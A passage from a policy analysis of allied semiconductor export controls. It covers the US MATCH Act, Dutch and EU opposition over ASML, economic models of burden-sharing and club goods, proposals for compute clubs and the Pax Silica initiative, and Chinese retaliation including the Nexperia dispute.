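If an ally did not match American controls, American officials would have to bring its exports under American law and deny the licences. The bill covers any foreign machine that contains controlled American content, however little. It also covers machines with chips that officials may presume were designed or made with American technology, which in practice means almost any machine with electronics. Officials could instead restrict the use of essential American components. They could then forbid a supplier in California to ship a part for a machine bound for China, without asserting authority over the Dutch company that assembles it.

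Officials could lift the controls once an ally adopted matching rules, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules. The House version would expire after five years.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) puts more weight on diplomacy. It describes an agreement that includes "positive incentives" for allies as the best and most lasting way to align controls. Before extending American law to an ally's exports, officials would have to certify that they had exhausted diplomacy with that country and that further delay would materially harm national security. Neither version sets aside money for incentives.

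### The bill in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on April 22, 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics tracker *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*. In July lawmakers moved to add it and two other export-control measures aimed at China to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the move, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure in that bill is much more likely to pass than one that needs its own vote.

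Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes POLITICO's December 3 report that he had signalled support for a slate of chip bills. As of December 7, the MATCH Act was not yet law. Congress was due to vote later that month, and the wording may change from the April versions before then.

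### The Dutch and European objections

In June the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington during a week in which he was also lobbying there against the bill. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton 2026) describes both efforts. The Dutch government hoped that joining would convince Congress that the Netherlands was a reliable partner and that ASML needed no further restrictions, but the bill continued to advance.

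By November the Dutch government had taken a harder tone. It formally rejected the bill, and on November 26 Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do any business in China. In *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, Quell (2026) also quotes him as saying that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to".

The dispute became a European one on November 30, when EU trade ministers met in Brussels. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch, according to POLITICO reporting that China's state news agency, Xinhua, relayed in *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Several ministers raised the bill with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Germany has its own reasons to object. Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML with optics and lasers, and the House bill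 counts components as equipment, so Germany might itself have to match the American controls.

Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said after the meeting that controls between allies must be "agreed, not imposed" (The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML's China business* (2026)). He offered closer coordination on an equal footing. He also called the EU's controls effective and said there was "no leakage" (Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026)). That is consistent with the House Select Committee's finding that ASML sold more to Chinese companies that Washington had restricted, because most of those sales were legal under Dutch rules. The bill's sponsors object to what the rules permit.

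In early December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, announced a direct appeal to Congress. Sjoerdsma then cut short a visit to Qatar to spend two days lobbying in Washington, according to *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026). "The Netherlands cannot accept this law coming into effect," Sjoerdsma said.

In April, before most of these protests, the sponsors argued that the bill would hold American and allied firms to the same rules. Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) described chipmaking equipment as a dual-use technology that supports China's military modernisation, and said that uniform controls served the allies' collective security. Senator Andy Kim said that the bill "reinforces using diplomacy", in a statement that Manufacturing Dive published. The bill's text partly supports him, because talks come first and allies that adopt equivalent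 controls keep their own licensing systems. But the talks would be about how to reach a standard that Washington had already chosen, which is what Šefčovič objects to.

Europeans also complain that Washington is inconsistent. The Swedish journalist Elvis Nilsson (2026), in *USA hotar EU-handeln igen*, accuses Trump of overlooking where America's most advanced chips end up while trying to stop European sales. The administration was still licensing exports of Nvidia's H200 processors to China case by case in December, according to Faisal. Congress may soon weaken this complaint. Another measure in the same package, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, which would give Washington a stronger case for asking the Dutch to give up their own sales.

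### When an ally should believe the threat

A threat changes an ally's behavior only if the ally believes the leader would carry it out. The leader will do so if it values the extra denial of chips more than the trade, trust and goodwill it would lose.

In the weakest-link example, where denial is only as strong as the laxer country's controls, Big and Little each withhold 4 units of exports when they decide separately. If Big could dictate to Little, it would choose 10 units for both. Big would then gain $3.16 billion and Little would lose $2.34 billion, compared with deciding separately. Suppose that forcing Little also costs Big something in retaliation and lost trust. Big will carry out its threat only if this cost is below $3.16 billion, so Little can ignore the threat if the cost is higher.

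But 10 units is more than the 7 that would be best for the two countries together. Big ignores what Little gives up, so compulsion can replace too little denial with too much. The two might do better by bargaining under the threat of compulsion. If they settle at 7, Big gains 2.60 and Little loses 0.76. Little prefers this to having 10 imposed on it, and so does Big if enforcing 10 would reduce its gain by more than about 0.57. A credible threat can then produce the best joint level without any payment, although Little is still worse off than before.

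The MATCH Act leaves limited room for such a settlement. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the bill as taking decisions away from the Commerce Department and writing them into law. This makes the threat more believable, because an administration with a choice would weigh a quarrel with Europe each time, and The Hague might reasonably expect it to back down. Under the bill, officials would have to act even if the quarrel harmed the United States more than the controls helped it. They would keep some discretion in judging whether an ally's rules had the "same practical effect" as American ones, and any compromise would probably have to depend on that judgment.

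Even a believable threat may not persuade an ally to change its own law. ASML would lose much the same sales whether the Dutch government matched the American controls or Washington imposed them on the company directly. Matching them would let the government keep control over its own licences, but refusing would let it tell Beijing that the decision was American and spare its ministers from defending a retreat in parliament. A government that expects to lose the sales anyway may find it safer to refuse. Washington would then stop the sales, but through an American rule that the ally resents and has no stake in enforcing.

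### What carrying it out would cost

ASML would probably obey, since it has American customers and suppliers and a large American workforce. JP Morgan's analysts seem to assume that it would. Darroch reports that they cut their forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because they expected Chinese orders for its less advanced tools to dry up if the bill became law.

ChinaTalk lists fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology as possible punishments for a company that does not obey. The last is the harshest, but Washington would find it hard to use against ASML because it would stop ASML from building EUV machines, which Intel and TSMC's factories in Arizona need and cannot buy elsewhere. Tokyo Electron is easier to punish because American firms make competing tools. Fines are a more believable threat against either company, and they may be enough because both do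 so much business in the United States.

European governments could make compliance harder. In 1982 the Reagan administration extended its ban on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to European firms that used American technology under licence. The British, French, West German and Italian governments backed their firms in fulfilling the contracts. Washington penalised several firms, then lifted the sanctions that November. The EU later adopted a blocking statute, a law that forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. When the EU invoked it to protect trade with Iran in 2018, many large companies left Iran anyway rather than risk their American business. ASML would face a similar choice, and it depends on its American business at least as much as they did.

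Retaliation against the United States itself is the larger risk. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) reports that Brussels is preparing for a scenario that could set off a new transatlantic trade confrontation. Washington also needs Dutch and Japanese officials for work it cannot do from a distance, such as checking what leaves their ports, sharing intelligence about buyers and investigating front companies. An extraterritorial rule can stop a large company from making a sale but cannot make a foreign government hire inspectors. Compulsion is therefore much better suited to lithography machines, which have few, visible sellers, than to finished chips, where smugglers matter more.

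### Whether firms would design out American parts

Allied toolmakers could try to escape the rule by removing American technology from their machines. A European satellite maker, now Thales Alenia Space, tried a similar approach after the United States placed commercial satellites under its strict arms-export rules in 1999. It sold satellites that it advertised as free of the American parts those rules covered, and Chinese operators were among the buyers.

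The de minimis threshold affects how tempting it is to replace American parts. At 25 percent, a company whose product has 30 percent controlled American content can escape the controls by replacing a few parts. At zero, it must replace all of them, so a partial redesign doesn't help. The bill's presumption about chips goes further, because a toolmaker would have to find electronics made without American software or machines. Almost no one outside China sells such chips, and chips made in China with American tools would not qualify either.

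For the next few years, the bill gives ASML little reason to redesign its machines. ASML would have to replace its own American light-source business to recover sales that JP Morgan puts at roughly a tenth of its revenue. Over a longer period the incentive is stronger, especially for companies that are choosing suppliers for a new tool and could avoid American parts at little extra cost. They might do so even without planning to sell to China, to keep Washington from deciding who their customers are. The five-year limit in the House bill weakens this incentive if companies expect Congress to let the rule lapse, since a redesign might not be ready before then.

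## The view that exclusive benefits will hold members together

A club that lets its members buy something valuable that outsiders cannot, such as the newest AI chips, would give allied governments a reason to want more American technology, whereas forcing allies to comply gives their firms a reason to remove it from their products. A government thinking about leaving the club would have to weigh the loss of that access against the exports it would regain.

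The security that a denial coalition produces is a public good, so it cannot be the reward that holds members together. Supporters of a club therefore want to tie it to a club good, a benefit that members share but can withhold from outsiders, so that a country must help provide the security before it receives the benefit.

### Why people pay to join a club

The economist James Buchanan set out the theory of clubs in 1965, and the usual example is a swimming pool. A pool that costs $12,000 a year costs two families $6,000 each and three families $4,000 each, but adding a twelfth family saves each of the other eleven only $91 and makes the pool more crowded. As Essential Scholars (2023) explains, there is a best number of members for a pool of a given size and a best size of pool for a given number of members, and Buchanan solved for both at once. Free riding does not arise because the club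 can keep out families that do not pay.

Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler, who wrote a standard textbook on public and club goods, stress that people join clubs voluntarily, so each member has to gain from belonging. The cost of excluding outsiders also has to be low, because a club that spends more on exclusion than it collects in fees would do better to let everyone in.

As with the pool, each new member leaves less for the others when advanced chips are scarce, because a processor in a Japanese data centre cannot also be in an Indian one. Copying a trained AI model costs almost nothing by comparison, but running it for many users also takes chips.

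### When the contributor keeps part of the benefit

*On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond* (Sandler and Murdoch, 2000) describes military spending using economists' joint-product model, in which an activity can produce both shared and private benefits. Nuclear missiles deter an attack on every ally at once. The benefits of border troops are only partly shared, since the troops can be stationed in front of one ally rather than another and are spread thinner along a longer frontier. British operations against terrorism in Northern Ireland benefited mainly Britain.

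This view depends on the excludable share, the part of the total benefit that a provider can keep for itself or withhold from others. A country cannot get this part from its allies' efforts, so it has to pay for it itself. Sandler and Murdoch conclude that as the share rises, large members carry less of the burden for small ones and total spending comes closer to the efficient level.

Suppose refusing an export costs a country $1 billion and is worth $1.5 billion to all the members together. If the whole benefit is public and the country receives a tenth of it, refusing brings it $0.15 billion, so it makes the sale. If half the benefit goes to the country alone, it gets $0.75 billion plus a tenth of the other half, or about $0.83 billion, which is still too little. It refuses the sale once more than about 63 percent of the benefit goes to it alone.

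Cornes and Sandler also showed that a country may contribute more when its allies do, if the private and shared benefits make each other more valuable. Chip controls might sometimes work this way, because a Dutch refusal to equip Chinese toolmakers protects ASML better if Japan refuses too.

For most exports, though, the main benefit is public. The excludable share is probably low, and members can raise it only by attaching a separate reward, such as a chip licence. Such a reward is harder to rely on than a true joint product because another government has to grant it to contributors and refuse it to everyone else. Britain needed no ally's permission to get its benefit in Northern Ireland.

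Some members can also demand more than others. Sandler and Murdoch imagine three square countries in a row, each with four sides to defend. An alliance reduces the number of sides they must guard from twelve to eight. The middle country has the best bargaining position because the other two share no border and would save nothing by allying without it. The Netherlands holds a similar position in lithography, so it can reasonably ask for more than a country whose controls the coalition could do without.

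### Nordhaus's climate club

The best-known attempt to work out how large a reward or penalty must be to keep countries in a coalition concerns climate change, where every country gains from the others' cuts in emissions. The economist Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, starts from a model in which countries that decide separately cut emissions by only about 12 percent as much as they should. Voluntary coalitions do little better. If countries are identical, the only stable coalitions have two or three members, because a larger coalition requires each member to make deeper cuts than it would choose alone, and a member that leaves still benefits from most of the others' cuts.

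In Nordhaus's club, members agree on a minimum carbon price, which each may apply through a tax or a permit system. To encourage other countries to join, they also charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making them.

Nordhaus simulated 15 countries and regions with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 per ton and tariffs from zero to 10 percent. No country joined when the tariff was zero. In one case the price was $25, the other rich countries had joined, and the United States was deciding whether to follow. Without a tariff, it was $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4 percent tariff, it was $44.1 billion better off inside, because it avoided the other members' tariffs and collected its own from countries still outside.

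A 3 percent tariff was enough for a club with a $25 carbon price target to capture all the potential gains from cooperation, and a club with a $50 target needed about 5 percent. With a $100 target, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring every country in. At medium tariffs, most countries preferred paying the tariff to joining, and the average carbon price was lower than under the $50 target. A chip coalition with very broad controls runs a similar risk of achieving less than it would with narrower ones.

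The tariff works partly because a large importer gains from imposing it, by keeping the revenue and pushing down the prices that foreign sellers receive. Nordhaus notes that most other sanctions "penalize the penalizer", so members hesitate to use them. The results assume that outsiders do not retaliate, and Nordhaus wanted changes to trade law that would forbid retaliation.

Nordhaus left out payments between members because they can make a coalition unstable. Suppose three countries divide a gain of 300 by majority vote. They might agree on 100 each, but two of them could then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and the third could make one of those two a better offer. Some majority can always gain by changing the division. A compute club that negotiated each member's chip quota could have the same problem. Letting every member buy freely would leave less to negotiate.

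### What could replace the tariff

Access to chips is the obvious exclusive benefit for a coalition to offer. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that chips are hard to stockpile because each new generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive. A country that left a chip club would feel the loss of access within a few years, however many chips it had bought beforehand.

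Withholding chips earns a country no revenue, unlike a tariff, but it sometimes costs very little. When Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, it can sell the chips it withholds from one customer to another for about the same price. Once supply catches up with demand, every refusal is a lost sale, and the company has a reason to lobby against enforcement. The threat to withhold chips is therefore most believable during a shortage.

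The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came close to being a chip club. It sorted countries into three groups, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that a small set of close American allies would have faced almost no restrictions. Because the rule never took effect, nobody knows whether membership in the top group would have changed any ally's export policy.

Investment is easier to offer than chips but harder to take back. A government can accept a factory and then relax its export rules, unless the money arrives in stages. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, advised the United States to combine investment abroad with access to useful AI applications, partly so that partners would feel less need for advanced computing power of their own.

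Shared access to the best American AI models would be a third kind of reward, but an uncertain one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced the American AI company Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) describes this alongside a Pax Silica summit at which 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity. The ban made no exception for members. It lasted about two weeks (Fortune, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington had also asked the AI company OpenAI to limit a new model to vetted partners. A government that had given up exports in return for model access could have lost that access overnight, even if it had kept all its promises.

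Military protection is worth far more to Japan, South Korea or the Netherlands than chips or investment, but these countries already have it through treaties that do not mention chipmaking tools. To make protection an exclusive benefit of the coalition, the United States would have to threaten to withdraw it. Olson and Zeckhauser's objection to expelling an ally applies here, because the United States would damage its own security to punish a few sales of equipment.

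### Proposals for a compute club

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, proposed a club with three commitments, modelled loosely on nuclear agreements. Members would regulate the most advanced AI systems in their own countries. The states that gain most from AI would share the benefits with the others, especially poorer ones. Members would also coordinate export controls and other measures to stop outsiders from undermining the first two commitments.

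The rewards could include subsidised use of AI models, computing capacity for running them, training for local staff, or cash. O'Keefe wants the receiving countries to help decide which. An international body would set standards, national governments would put most of them into law, and inspectors and other members would check compliance. A government that broke the rules could lose its membership and its access to advanced hardware and software.

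O'Keefe also points out that a country could collect chips and model weights (the files that contain a trained model) as benefits of membership and then leave with them. Access that the provider can switch off, such as a cloud service, avoids this problem, but it is worth less to members because it leaves them more dependent on the provider.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would work more like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which members restrict exports of nuclear material to countries that do not accept inspection. Members would have to follow safety rules set by an international AI agency and keep track of their advanced chips. Only countries in good standing could import such chips in large numbers. Belfield would build the system in four phases:

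- Chipmakers and sellers record every transfer of an advanced chip in a shared registry.
- Each holder becomes responsible for the chips it has, and auditors check a random sample.
- Manufacturers add security features to the chips, including location checks.
- Members withhold chips from countries that stay out.

Belfield suggests that a country that accepted these terms could regain access later. China has no such option under the present controls. Belfield also concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling and would divide the world into countries that are allowed advanced chips and countries that are not. Big importers without AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent being told what to do. Belfield separately proposes that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models in a joint project, which would give allies a share in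 the technology itself.

Both proposals mix denial with some restraint, since members must limit their own developers. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, drafted a treaty in November 2025 that is mainly about restraint. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, until developers can do so safely. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They would also put all but small clusters of AI chips under monitoring and prohibit some research, but people could keep using existing AI.

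A chip club is a less natural fit for such a treaty. Members mostly benefit from one another's restraint, but a country that stays out gets the same benefit and remains free to train the models that members have given up. Members could deny it chips, which would hurt France or Brazil badly but matter much less to a country that can make its own. China might join to end the present export controls, but it could not use the chips for the large training runs it would be giving up.

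Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, starts with countries that have few chips and will not get many. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, would let them use downloadable AI models freely, with safeguards in the hardware to record or limit what people do with the models. An international institution with some of the nuclear inspectorate's functions would oversee the system. Gomes would offer members permission and support, whereas O'Keefe and Belfield would offer them advanced chips, so a member that cheated under Gomes's system would have less to lose.

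### What Pax Silica offers

Pax Silica is the closest thing to a working club. Its members get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects, according to Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026). In March the United States announced an investors' consortium with a target of $4 trillion and said it would contribute $250 million. The founders include the Japanese company SoftBank and Singapore's state investor Temasek, according to Tom's Hardware. At the June summit, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs the initiative, announced Pax Pass, which would give members faster, pre-approved handling of AI goods shipped through Panama. The European Commission expects new opportunities for European business (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

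Most of this is still only planned. Bean found few tangible results beyond a handful of projects, including a training scheme with Stanford University, and warned that the initiative will suffer if partners see no clear benefits.

Some benefits are also open to non-members. The State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026) offers up to $50 million to American organisations to build a cargo-checking platform, first in Panama and then elsewhere. Under the project, later beneficiaries may include economies that Washington hopes to recruit. The department's funding priorities include Taiwan, which has not signed. Helping a country before it joins may help to recruit it, but it also makes joining less urgent.

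Members also have few obligations in return. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some people described Pax Silica as a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints. But the Pax Silica declaration is non-binding, and Kazakhstan signed it in June and then also joined China's rival AI framework. In August, Reuters obtained a draft American letter telling the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement to choose between the American and Chinese initiatives. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the draft said. The State Department would not comment on it, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it.

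A rule against double membership would make the club more exclusive, but it would also force governments to compare the American and Chinese offers, and they might not always prefer the American one. NIICE's *Pax Silica*, written from the Philippines' point of view, contrasts the American emphasis on trust and resource partnerships with the development projects that WAICO, a China-led organisation, promises in poorer countries. Kazakhstan has minerals that both sides want, so it could lose more by choosing one side than either side would lose by letting it belong to both.

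### Whether a club could exclude the Netherlands

Nordhaus's conditions for a successful club include that members can exclude outsiders without much harm to themselves, which is difficult when the outsiders are the countries with the strongest chokepoints. Suppose Washington stopped Nvidia from selling chips to the Netherlands because ASML was still selling to Chinese factories. Goods move freely within the European Union, and a data centre in Germany can serve a company in Amsterdam. To enforce the ban, Washington would have to restrict other European countries as well, or police what American cloud companies sell to Dutch customers. The Dutch government could also respond by holding up exports of the EUV machines needed to make the chips.

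Access to chips is therefore a stronger reason to stay for countries that buy chips than for countries that help to make them. The United Arab Emirates wants large data centres and has no lithography industry, so it would gain a good deal from membership and give up few sales to China. The United States can ask such a country to guard its chips against resale. The Netherlands and Japan have much more to withhold from China, and they can already buy American chips.

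If a country already has access, a club can only offer to let it keep that access, which makes the reward hard to distinguish from a threat. Nordhaus acknowledges this and calls the tariff a sanction. A chip club built on the same principle would provoke some of the same resentment as the MATCH Act, although allies could accept the penalty and keep exporting.

The American licences for H200 sales to China also make the benefit less exclusive, because they let China, the coalition's target, buy some of what members are supposed to get in return for their restraint.

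### Whether the benefit exceeds the lost sales

A tenth of ASML's expected annual revenue in 2028 is several billion euros, while the American contribution to Pax Silica's investment consortium is $250 million for all the members together. The comparison is rough, because private investors might add far more, and a government might value secure supplies of chips and minerals more than any export contract. But investors who expect a profit in the Netherlands may invest there anyway, and investment that would have come without Pax Silica is not a reason to stay in it.

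Losses and gains also fall on different companies inside each country. ASML and its suppliers would bear most of the cost of tighter Dutch controls, while cheaper or more reliable computing would benefit thousands of companies, each of which might hardly notice. One large employer with a clear loss usually lobbies more effectively than many companies with small gains. Offering toolmakers a direct benefit, such as guaranteed orders from new factories in member countries, would address this better than offering general access to chips.

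### Other suppliers

Membership is worth only the difference between what the club offers and the best alternative. If American chips are worth $5 billion a year to a country and Chinese ones would be worth $3 billion, leaving costs it $2 billion a year. In the earlier example, Little needed at least $2.65 billion to restrict its exports, so this benefit would not keep it in the club. Chinese chips could therefore draw members away even if they were worse than American ones, if the gap is small enough. O'Keefe accepts that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken Chips for Peace unless China joined.

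Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, similarly lower the value of shared model access. Smaller versions run on ordinary servers and are enough for many uses in a country that could never train a leading model itself. Gomes argues that when Western governments and companies restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users move to providers outside Western rules.

The effect on chips is less clear. Free open-weight models remove one reason to buy large numbers of processors, because a country no longer needs to train its own model. But serving a strong model to millions of people still takes a great deal of computing power, so a government that can get the model for free may want chips even more. Open-weight models probably damage a club built on access to American AI services more than one built on access to hardware.

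### More members, more borders to watch

Each additional member enlarges the club's market and strengthens its threat of exclusion. But each also has easy access to chips and gives companies another place from which to ship them to China. If every member had an independent 5 percent chance of letting a large shipment through in a given year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 23 percent for a club of five and about 74 percent for a club of 26, roughly the size of Pax Silica.

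Belfield's registry would limit the problem at the first sale, because it could start with reports from only six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. After the first sale, the club depends on customs officers and inspectors in every member country. Expelling a country whose officials perform badly would also cut off its honest data centres, and other governments with weak customs services would have good reason to oppose the precedent.

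## The view that allies disagree about threats and costs

On the fourth view, allies want different controls. Rewards and penalties make sense if allies want roughly the same controls and lack only a reason to pay for them. But the Dutch government, for example, may believe that a ban on servicing older machines would add little to anyone's security or would cost the Netherlands too much. If so, a Dutch refusal is a disagreement about how much of the burden the Netherlands should bear rather than free riding.

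### When doing less is not shirking

A rough test for free riding is whether a country would do more if nobody else did anything. In the earlier example, Little values total denial G at 4 ln G and would supply 4 units alone but none beside Big's 10, so it is free riding by 4 units. Suppose instead that Little thinks the danger is a quarter as great and values denial at only ln G. It would then supply 1 unit alone, so free riding explains at most 1 of the 4 units that Big's officials think are missing, and a difference of opinion explains the other 3. The arithmetic is the same if Little fears the rival as much as before but loses $4 billion per unit instead of $1 billion.

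How much Little values denial affects what Big should ask for. With the original values, Little's 4 extra units left the two countries $0.71 billion better off together. When Little values denial at ln G, those units still cost $4 billion but are worth only $3.70 billion to the pair. The best total is then 11 units, and Big leaves the pair worse off if it insists on 14.

A government with sincere doubts about chip controls can sound like one that wants others to bear the costs, so its actions in other areas are better evidence of its motives than its ministers' statements about chips. In December 2022 Japan decided to raise its defence spending to 2 percent of GDP by 2027, largely because of China, so doubt about the Chinese threat probably explains little of its caution over chipmaking tools. Japanese officials more likely expect high costs or doubt that further bans would work. The Netherlands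 has also raised its military spending, but mainly because of Russia, so a Dutch minister who says China is less of a threat than Washington believes may well be sincere.

### Agreeing on terms and keeping to them

Governments face an enforcement problem when they want the same deal but each is tempted to cheat on it, and a bargaining problem when each would prefer some deal to none but they want different deals. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that governments almost always have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, whether the subject is trade, arms control or the environment.

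The two problems also affect each other. Suppose Big wants a broad list of controlled goods and Little wants a narrow one. Each government's preferred list is worth $3 billion a year to it, and the other list is worth $1 billion. A government that signs and then cheats gains $4 billion that year, but the deal then collapses and is worth nothing to anyone.

If the rivalry with the target is likely to last about three years, Little will cheat on the broad list, because $4 billion now is worth more than $1 billion a year for three years. If it is likely to last about ten, Little will comply. But a longer expected rivalry also gives Little more reason to hold out for the narrow list. Refusing the broad list costs it $1 billion a year, and winning the narrow one would bring an extra $2 billion in every later year. If the rivalry has a one in ten chance of ending each year, Little gains by holding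 out for up to about ten years, provided it expects Big to give way eventually. If the chance is one in three, Little gains only if it holds out for less than three years. Big can reason the same way. Fearon concluded that a long future makes agreements easier to enforce but can also lead governments to delay agreeing.

Few officials expect the rivalry with China to end soon, so this model predicts long quarrels over terms and few broken promises. That is roughly what has happened. American officials have said since 2022 that they want as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. The Dutch government gave parliament narrower aims in March 2023, such as keeping Dutch technology out of military use and avoiding dependence on others. Governments with such different aims would write different control lists. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security called the 2023 alignment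 a political success, but added in *Choking on Export Controls?* (2025) that Japan and the Netherlands never matched every American control, including the one that stops American citizens from working in advanced Chinese factories.

The 2023 terms are still secret, so nobody outside the three governments can be sure that all of them kept their promises, but the disputed Dutch and Japanese sales seem to have been mostly legal in the sellers' home countries. Inspections and penalties are of little use when the parties have not agreed on what counts as cheating. On this view, the MATCH Act would impose penalties while the governments are still negotiating.

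### What each country has to lose

The big toolmakers' dependence on China rose after the controls began, as Chinese factories stocked up. The companies' accounts give roughly these shares of sales:

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML (machines only) | 14% | 29% | 41% |
| Tokyo Electron (year from April) | 24% | 44% | 42% |
| Applied Materials | 28% | 27% | 37% |
| Lam Research | 31% | 26% | 42% |

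In 2025 China's share of sales fell to about 33 percent at ASML, 34 percent at Lam and 30 percent at Applied Materials. ASML forecast at the start of 2026 that China would provide about a fifth of its sales that year.

By 2024 the four companies depended on China to a similar degree, so these shares alone cannot explain why allied governments are more reluctant than Washington. The size of each economy matters more. ASML's Chinese sales in 2024, including servicing, were about €10 billion, or 0.9 percent of Dutch GDP. Tokyo Electron's were roughly 0.17 percent of Japan's GDP, and those of the three largest American toolmakers were about 0.07 percent of America's.

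The American figure leaves out chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, estimated the Chinese market for its data-centre chips at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's November 2025 earnings call. Huang had a reason to estimate high, but even if he is right, chips and tools together equal about 0.25% of American GDP. The Dutch figure overstates the national loss, because much of the price of an ASML machine goes to foreign suppliers such as Zeiss. All of these figures count sales at stake, and existing controls have stopped only some of those sales. Even so, a complete ban would plainly hurt the Dutch economy more than the American one.

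### Chinese retaliation

China can add to these costs, and some of its measures have hurt countries that had no part in the dispute. In July 2023, days after the Dutch published their new rules, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in specialised chips and fibre optics. The requirement covered sales to every country. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its controls, China banned exports of both metals to the United States alone.

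In April 2025 China answered American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements, some of which go into the strong magnets in car motors. The requirement applied to exports to every country, and some factories in Europe and Japan halted production for lack of magnets, although their governments had not imposed the tariffs.

China has also targeted the United States. Besides the metals ban, in 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from the American memory maker Micron. It has been careful with ASML because Chinese factories need the company's machines, and an ally's other industries are easier to hurt.

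### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese technology group Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips for airbags, car lights and power systems. In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List, saying it had helped the Chinese government acquire sensitive chip technology. American companies need a licence to supply organisations on the list, and licences are usually hard to get. The restrictions did not apply to Nexperia because it was a separate company under Dutch law.

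In September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one. By the end of the month, the Dutch government had used Cold War emergency powers to take control of Nexperia's Dutch operations. In early October, Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, lost his position, and an independent Dutch administrator took over Wingtech's voting rights. The government denied that it had acted under American pressure. But *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination* (Tan, 2026) cites court documents in which Dutch officials told the company that it might win an exemption if it removed Zhang.

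More than 70 percent of Nexperia's chips pass through China for assembly, testing or packaging. Beijing blocked their export and told Nexperia's Chinese staff to ignore orders from the Dutch headquarters. By late October, Volkswagen and Volvo had warned that they might have to close factories.

President Trump and President Xi settled the matter days later as part of a one-year trade truce. The United States postponed the ownership rule for a year, China paused its controls on rare earths, and on November 1 China said it would allow exports of Nexperia's chips again. The Dutch government later gave up its control of the company as a gesture of goodwill. European carmakers did not find a way around the shortage until January 2026, and a Dutch court case over Nexperia's management was still under way early that year.

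Tan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, concludes that allies who bear the cost of American decisions without being consulted will eventually stop cooperating. The Dutch have not yet done so. Their controls on ASML remain in place, and they chose to seize Nexperia, which the American rule did not require. But that rule and China's response to it hurt Dutch carmakers, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed on the remedy without the Dutch. Dutch officials therefore have good reason to expect the next round of controls to cost more than Washington estimates.

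Tan proposes that allies promise to respond to such pressure together. If Beijing withheld chips from one member, all of them would restrict exports to China of goods it cannot easily replace, such as precision machine tools and aircraft parts. Members not under attack would have to give up sales to help the one that was, so this promise would be as hard to keep as the original controls.

### American chip sales to China

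Allies may also doubt that Washington believes the threat is as great as it says. The Netherlands gave up sales of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines to China. TSMC uses those machines to make Nvidia's H200, a powerful processor that is a generation or more behind the newest. Tan argues that by letting Nvidia sell H200s to China, the United States signals to allies that sharing the burden is a "one-way street".

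The first relaxation led to few sales. After Washington reversed its April 2025 ban on the weaker H20, Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from Chinese H20 sales. Nvidia then sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025. According to VectorShift's summary, large orders never came because of political tension and stronger Chinese competition.

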